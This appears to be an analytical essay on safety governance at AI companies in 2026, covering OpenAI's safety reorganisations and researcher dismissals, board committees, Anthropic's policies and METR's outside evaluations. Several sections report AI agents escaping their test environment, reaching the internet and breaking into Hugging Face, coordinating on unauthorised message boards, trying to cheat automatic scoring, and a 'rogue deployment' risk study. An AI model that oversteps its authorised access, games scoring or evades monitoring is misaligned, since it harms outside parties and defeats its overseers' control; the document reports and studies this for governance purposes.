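- Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026. By August he had moved to work on AI that improves itself, as Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports.

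There is no public evidence that any of them lost the job because of an unwelcome finding, and Candela's announcement suggests the decision was his own. But a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real power. A head who leaves within months has little time to gain that kind of power.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now each handle one kind of risk, such as biological or cyber. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Dividing the work was not entirely new, since a spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025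 that several teams shared it.

Jain had just replaced Johannes Heidecke, who left the company. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the safety department's reporting line also changed that July, and that it now answers to Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the merger would let safety engineers influence a model's development and launch much earlier. That is a good reason, and it follows from premise R1, that people close to the work know the most about it. But the merger also makes one executive responsible for both building models and checking them, the conflict that Congress tried to remove from the Atomic Energy Commission.

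### Caputo's analysis

OpenAI's board has had the power to overrule managers on safety throughout these changes. How well it could use this power depended on what it knew. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, traced how a warning would reach the board.

The Preparedness team tested a model and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The group decided whether to send the case to the company's leaders and the board, and could recommend safeguards. The leaders then decided what to do, and the board could veto their decision. But the chief executive appointed the group's members and chair, and had to consult the board but didn't need its approval. Membership rotated every year, so members had little time to build experience, and neither they nor the Preparedness team were protected from removal. The board was supposed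 to check the chief executive's power, but it relied on information from people the chief executive had chosen.

Suppose the Preparedness team identifies 80% of the serious risks in new models, and the advisers pass on only half of those because they consider the rest too minor to delay a launch. The board then hears about 40% of the serious risks and cannot veto a launch because of the others. If the team could report directly to the board, the board would hear about 80%, but it would also hear more of the false alarms that the advisers are there to filter out.

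Caputo's remedy borrows from independent government agencies. The governors of the Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered terms of 14 years, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also earns its own income from government securities, so Congress cannot put pressure on it through the budget. Caputo proposed similar protections within an AI company:

- The safety teams would report directly to the board or a similar body, outside the chief executive's control.
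- The board would have to approve appointments to the advisory group.
- Members of the advisory group and the Preparedness team would have removal protection.
- A separate fund, which did not depend on the company's growth, would pay for their work.

Caputo admits that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards the benefits of AI. American courts have become more hostile to independent agencies for similar reasons, and President Trump's dismissal of a nuclear safety commissioner in 2025 showed that their protection can be weak. Caputo thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

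Under the proposal, a separate fund would secure salaries, but safety staff would still have a stake in the share price. To remove that stake, the fund would also have to replace their shares, which would be expensive at a company where shares can be worth far more than salaries. Much would also depend on the board's appetite for risk, as it does with bank risk officers.

### What has changed since 2024

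The board's Safety and Security Committee has changed the most. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, it had three directors and six employees, one of whom was Altman, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September, a few weeks before Caputo's article, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. By late 2025 it had four members, all directors.

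OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware formalised the committee's power to halt a release. They also let Kolter attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information the board receives. Kolter says in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. The agreements still matter because OpenAI would now have trouble abolishing the committee quietly.

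Kolter would not say whether the committee has ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee's veto has worked in private or has never been used. Premise R3, that an inside overseer's authority holds even when using it is expensive, has not been publicly tested in the committee's case.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. A day later, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His willingness to say this in public suggests that his appointment is probably not just symbolic, but he still has to rely on the company's staff for information about new models.

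The agreements also dealt with releases, but OpenAI's worst known accident happened before a release. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A committee that only judged finished models could not have prevented this.

OpenAI has since added earlier checks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the results and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them, so it is unclear which cases must reach the directors. When OpenAI reorganised its safety work in early 2025, it put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by a long-standing employee and with one-year terms.

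The directors are therefore better able to act than they were in 2024, but they still depend on the company's staff for information. None of these changes gave safety staff the protection from removal or the separate fund that Caputo proposed.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on safety and making models follow human intentions. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI models. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, the idea behind the employees' letter that July.

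The three say OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express (2026) quotes a post in which he says talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Researchers monitor this by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and some newer designs put less of that reasoning into words.

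Balesni's account is similar. He says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking it. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared.

Wang, by contrast, says that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. The researchers also wrote that she had opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive.

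OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

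The three set out their concerns in a letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to

- keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping it;
- preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models;
- keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones; and
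- set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

They also wanted OpenAI to share the letter widely among its staff. A research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. OpenAI said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and that preserving the ability to monitor models needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Mowshowitz, writing in the newsletter thezvi, thought this agreement was weak evidence, because OpenAI would have said the same whether or not it meant it.

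OpenAI followed through on the outside assessors. In November it announced agreements with four, including METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR, but it did not. The agreements do not meet the more practical request, which was to specify how much an employee may say to an assessor.

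Nobody outside the company can yet settle who is right. The lack of a written explanation and the researchers' prominence in safety work make a pretext plausible. But Korbak had said publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad to be allowed to say so. In their letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three write that OpenAI had encouraged them to disagree openly and consult outside experts. Wang's access to the inbox is also a legitimate concern for an employer, whatever the explanation.

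A similar dispute followed the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in 2024. OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information, but he says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that year, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. Fortune (2024) reported his view that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

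Under removal protection, OpenAI could still have dismissed someone who had seriously mishandled information, but it would have had to prove this to somebody other than the managers involved, such as the Safety and Security Committee, which could have examined the evidence in confidence. Without such a hearing, the remaining staff have to guess whether the dismissal was justified. In the model of the overseer's choice, an employee with a salary of 100 and unvested shares worth 300 loses 1,200 if dismissed. If employees used to think that speaking frankly to an outside evaluator carried a 2% risk of dismissal, and now think the risk is 10%, their expected loss from speaking frankly rises from 24 to 120. This happens even if OpenAI's account is true, as long as employees don't believe it.

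### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's safety policy includes formal protections for internal critics. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* created a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy, and Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar. In early 2026 Anthropic also expanded its rules against retaliation and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. These rules protect people who make reports, but they don't protect safety researchers' jobs in general or give the safety teams a budget.

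Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies four possible vetoes for big advances in capability, held by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The first two are executives who also have to keep the company competitive. The trust is the most independent of the four, and it gained some useful powers in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now has to brief it regularly, and the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but its choice needs the trust's approval. This is weaker than the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, because the company can still propose the reviewers it likes best.

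A veto also needs a standard to apply, and Anthropic's policy now sets a weaker one. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues, as it does about a slowdown, that acting alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. The company states that the public goals in its new safety roadmap are not hard commitments.

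That argument may be right about the industry as a whole, but an internal safety officer who could once say that the policy required a pause now has to persuade executives that pausing is wise. Anthropic has also revised the policy often. The July 2026 version is the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth that year. Frequent revision makes sense in a field that changes so quickly, but a rule may have changed by the time an overseer needs to apply it.

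An early revision to Anthropic's testing rules shows how hard it can be to tell improvement from a gradual loosening of standards. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Whoever checked compliance deserves credit for the disclosure. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but it also relaxed the rule Anthropic had just broken.

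Google DeepMind relies on internal committees. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, if a model reaches certain dangerous levels of ability, the company reviews the case for its safety before release, and internal committees approve the response. One of these, the AGI Safety Council, is led by a co-founder, Shane Legg. The council has expertise and seniority, but its members work for Google. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. In April 2025 Obsolete noted that Google had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model available, so outsiders could not see the findings of any review that had taken place.

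### What internal teams have achieved

Safety staff have affected several decisions that lost their companies money or time. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI held back in September 2026. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. The model was more persistent at finishing tasks than its predecessors but not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. According to Jain in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. The delay was a judgement about quality and control rather than a response to a catastrophic danger that anyone would have had to stop, so a weak safety team could easily have lost the argument.

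In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Glaese said researchers could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. In late September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models.

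Written policies have also had some effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company rated Astra, an earlier model in the same series, as "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Astra was the first OpenAI model to get that rating, which triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, the policy the Preparedness team had worked under. OpenAI applied the existing threshold, although it had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework and so would have had an opportunity to loosen the threshold first.

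OpenAI's safeguards have improved. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI once promised the Superalignment team the same figure, but the monitoring is an overhead on the company's work, not a budget that safety researchers control. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which they had actually broken into Hugging Face.

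A replay is an easy test because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so a real breach in September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

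Anthropic's staff have also met a difficult goal. The company rewards outsiders who find ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and it aimed to match or exceed their findings with its own by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that staff built an automated system to search for such weaknesses and compared its results with what outsiders had found between April and September 2026. Anthropic itself judged in October that it had met the goal. But a team that tries to find more weaknesses in its own company's safeguards than outsiders do is doing useful work that a body without access could not do.

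The safety teams' power in these cases is harder to judge. OpenAI's executives made the final decisions, and they had other reasons to be cautious. The pauses followed the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI. The safety staff supplied the evidence, which supports R1, and outside pressure probably made the executives more willing to listen. None of the cases shows that a safety team could have stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted.

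Some people who know OpenAI well think the changes do not go far enough. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its major launches, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear, which guarantees occasional failures. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI's new procedures do have several layers, so part of the disagreement is about whether a company in such a hurry will maintain them.

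California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had helped to secure the Safety and Security Committee's powers a year earlier, sued OpenAI in November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta blames the Hugging Face incident on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. Anthropic disclosed a comparable problem in July, when it said that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests.

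The public record probably misses many of safety teams' successes and failures. When a researcher persuades a colleague to fix a flaw months before launch, there is no delay for anyone to report. There is also usually no record when managers talk a researcher out of raising a flaw.

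## Outside evaluators of AI companies

METR, the outside evaluator that Tomek Korbak dealt with at OpenAI, began as a team within another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work. After some people came to think METR was the companies' auditor, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model.

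A confidentiality agreement covered the work, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence a release. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. The testers of GPT-4 could not fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task), which can bring out abilities that don't show up in response to ordinary questions. They never saw the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

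In 2023, METR was independent of the companies (F1), but it could not see enough to judge (F2) and its findings had no definite consequences (F3). METR has since negotiated much better terms, although no law required companies to give it access.

### Who pays the evaluators

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its listed funders include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests AI models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

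AI companies let METR use their models for free. In one investigation in 2026, it used about $400,000 worth, less than 1% of the money it had just raised, so it could have paid. But only the developers can give it access to unreleased models.

In the model of the overseer's choice, access can therefore take the place of the fee. Suppose a year's access to one company is worth 100 to an evaluator, and a harsh report has a one in ten chance of ending it. With a discount factor of 0.9, future access is worth 900, so the harsh report has an expected loss of 90. This pressure affects even an evaluator whose only aim is to inform the public, because it may honestly decide that softening one report is justified if doing so allows several more investigations. Heavier penalties for false reports would not help much, since an evaluator can soften a report without writing anything false.

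Donors may also be a source of bias. Some of METR's donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are particularly worried about catastrophic risks. Any pressure from them probably favours alarming findings, whereas a company would want reassuring ones.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups in a field of mostly non-profit evaluators. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that the problem was money and that evaluators would need a viable business model. Such a model could compromise their independence if AI companies are the only customers.

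Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it does not need customers. It also has an official mandate, which METR lacks, but this does not guarantee access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports, and the institute evidently could not compel it to do so.

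### Levels of access

Evaluators can have access to a model and still learn little about it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for testing. They describe three levels:

- At the lowest, evaluators have "black-box" access, so they can put questions to the model and read its answers, but they get little background information.
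- At the middle level they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and receive substantial information about it.
- At the highest they have full "white-box" access, which includes fine-tuning, and comprehensive information about matters such as training data and safeguards.

A model might be able to plan a cyberattack but refuse when asked. A black-box tester could mistake the refusal for inability, whereas a tester who can fine-tune the model could train it to stop refusing and then see what it can do. Charnock and colleagues call the first tester's mistake a false negative and argue that deeper access makes it less likely.

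Outside evaluators can also be short of time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. A week leaves little time to design new tests or repeat one that went wrong.

Companies can reasonably object to deeper access because an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and rules that limit each evaluator to the information the job requires. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

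These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access some public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several companies' secrets is an obvious target.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR regularly reviews Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a critique of it by Anthropic's own staff. METR also interviewed employees, gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the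 report or its evidence.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. An early draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with the report, while the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The review therefore had consequences, mostly changes to a document. METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. A company that wanted to deceive its reviewers could have answered the checklist falsely, and the reviewers might well not have noticed.

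METR was harsher the following year. It concluded that the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of using AI to automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. That is some evidence against the worry that a critical evaluator will lose its access. But this is only one case, and METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning without calling its models dangerous. An evaluator that advised against releasing a profitable model would test the company's tolerance more.

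### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also gave METR private information about what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what confidential information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication,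 and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

This clearly improved on METR's earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit its reports for approval. But the companies kept two powers they could have used to change what the public read.

First, a company could leave unannounced at any point before it approved the release of its information. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left. The report would have covered only the other four, and readers would have had no way to know that two had left. Nothing suggests that this happened. But even if no company left, METR knew while writing the report that any of the four could leave.

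The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark all of these removals in the text.

METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It rarely contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

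Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing, but the lack of comparisons between companies is a bigger loss. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations pressures utilities by telling their chief executives one another's grades, whereas a reader of METR's report cannot tell which of the four companies most needs to improve.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its admission is a reason to believe that it is trying to be honest. But the effect could still have been large. The buyers' agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment also admitted to some bias, yet they greatly underestimated it.

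### The Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR had to investigate the incident inside OpenAI while the company was still investigating it too. It agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, started work at OpenAI's offices that evening and planned to stay for two days.

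OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, what they had done and whether they had tried to hide it. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the models were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were good enough.

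OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. This period excluded the unauthorised message boards its agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of what a full investigation of such an incident might require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators might search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of the data to study how those parts had influenced the behaviour. OpenAI's terms did not cover that kind of work.

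OpenAI extended the investigation from two days to six because the first evidence was incomplete. It initially supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators questioned the data in a report to OpenAI, which invited them back for two days in early August. After they explained in a second report what was still missing, OpenAI invited them back in the middle of the month. This time it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

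The extra days improved the report. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. Without the later visits, they would have had to describe the incident from a small sample that OpenAI had picked. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the original plan would have let it end the visits after two days.

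Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and aimed to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

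OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

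OpenAI's feedback went beyond confidential information, and in response Wijk and colleagues corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their findings, but they explain in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions.

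Outsiders cannot judge how much these changes mattered without seeing the earlier drafts. A change in emphasis can matter even when the facts stay the same, because many people read only the summary. Publishing OpenAI's comments beside the final text would have let readers judge for themselves, although OpenAI would first have had to remove confidential details.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Most transcripts were too long to read in full, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They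 could not question the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it ran to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's account in advance, and checking it was not part of their job. Readers therefore got an independent description of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's own assessment of how well it had responded.

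In a comment on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader objected to OpenAI's terms. The reader blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies refused, the reader argued, the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, since the investigation was much better than none but left out the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI.

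### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement. According to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), Amodei's essay set out three steps for slowing AI development: evaluators inside every frontier AI company, common safety standards with limits on the rate of progress, and international coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did. Its evaluators would have permanent, employee-like access so they could check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training.

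The essay also covered publication. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni* reports that evaluators would publish without editorial control and that Anthropic would not be able to redact a conclusion just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge.

The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas for preventing this included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

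Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its talks, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

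Trade secrets complicate outside evaluation because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and important for safety. A description of how a company trained a model to work for days without help would interest competitors, but it would also help outsiders judge how the model might misbehave. If the company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can make an unwelcome finding look weak by removing the evidence for it.

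Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Reuters reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic set up three tiers of evaluator:

- Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that was checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.
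- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some of it.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR was the only one in October.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. The threat of public criticism is a useful restraint, and it does the company no harm if its redactions are honest.

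Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator must meet: expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. These correspond closely to premises F1 and F2. None concerns F3, which is about what the company must do after an unwelcome finding.

### What Anthropic's redactions removed

An investigation that METR published on 5 November shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with much uncertainty.

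Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for these conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. In 2025, by contrast, it had found Anthropic's redactions relatively small and justified. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for predicting how long the acceleration will last.

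Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. McCandlish also said the investigation had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

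The second reason is strong if true, but only people who have seen the evidence can tell whether it is. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning in private and say publicly whether it agreed. The public would still not see the evidence, but they would no longer have to rely on a single organisation.

METR still published its conclusion two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower progress. This shows that METR could publish an awkward finding, though it may have been less awkward for investors, who are attracted to a company that improves its products twice as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, and that METR's team did not fully agree about the evidence.

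### Scale and selection

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because big banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and said readers might mistake a check of a few areas for a check of the whole company. He still preferred the arrangement to none and called it a pilot.

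METR could not easily send many more people. Its website lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders, so teams of six at four companies would use nearly all of them. AI can do some of the reading, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, but its summaries can be unreliable, as they were there. More money would help only if METR could find people with the right expertise, and AI companies are trying to hire them too.

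John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told the same magazine that companies rarely give outsiders this much access voluntarily, and that he hoped others would follow. Six people can also be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a company completed a promised test before a release, even if they could not check every safeguard.

The companies choose their evaluators, and a larger team would not solve that problem. The factories in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, had to accept an auditor assigned at random. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US government science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even if nobody says so.

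Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. These ties conflict with the minimum conditions evaluators have proposed, and fit badly with Anthropic's own condition that an evaluator should be financially independent.

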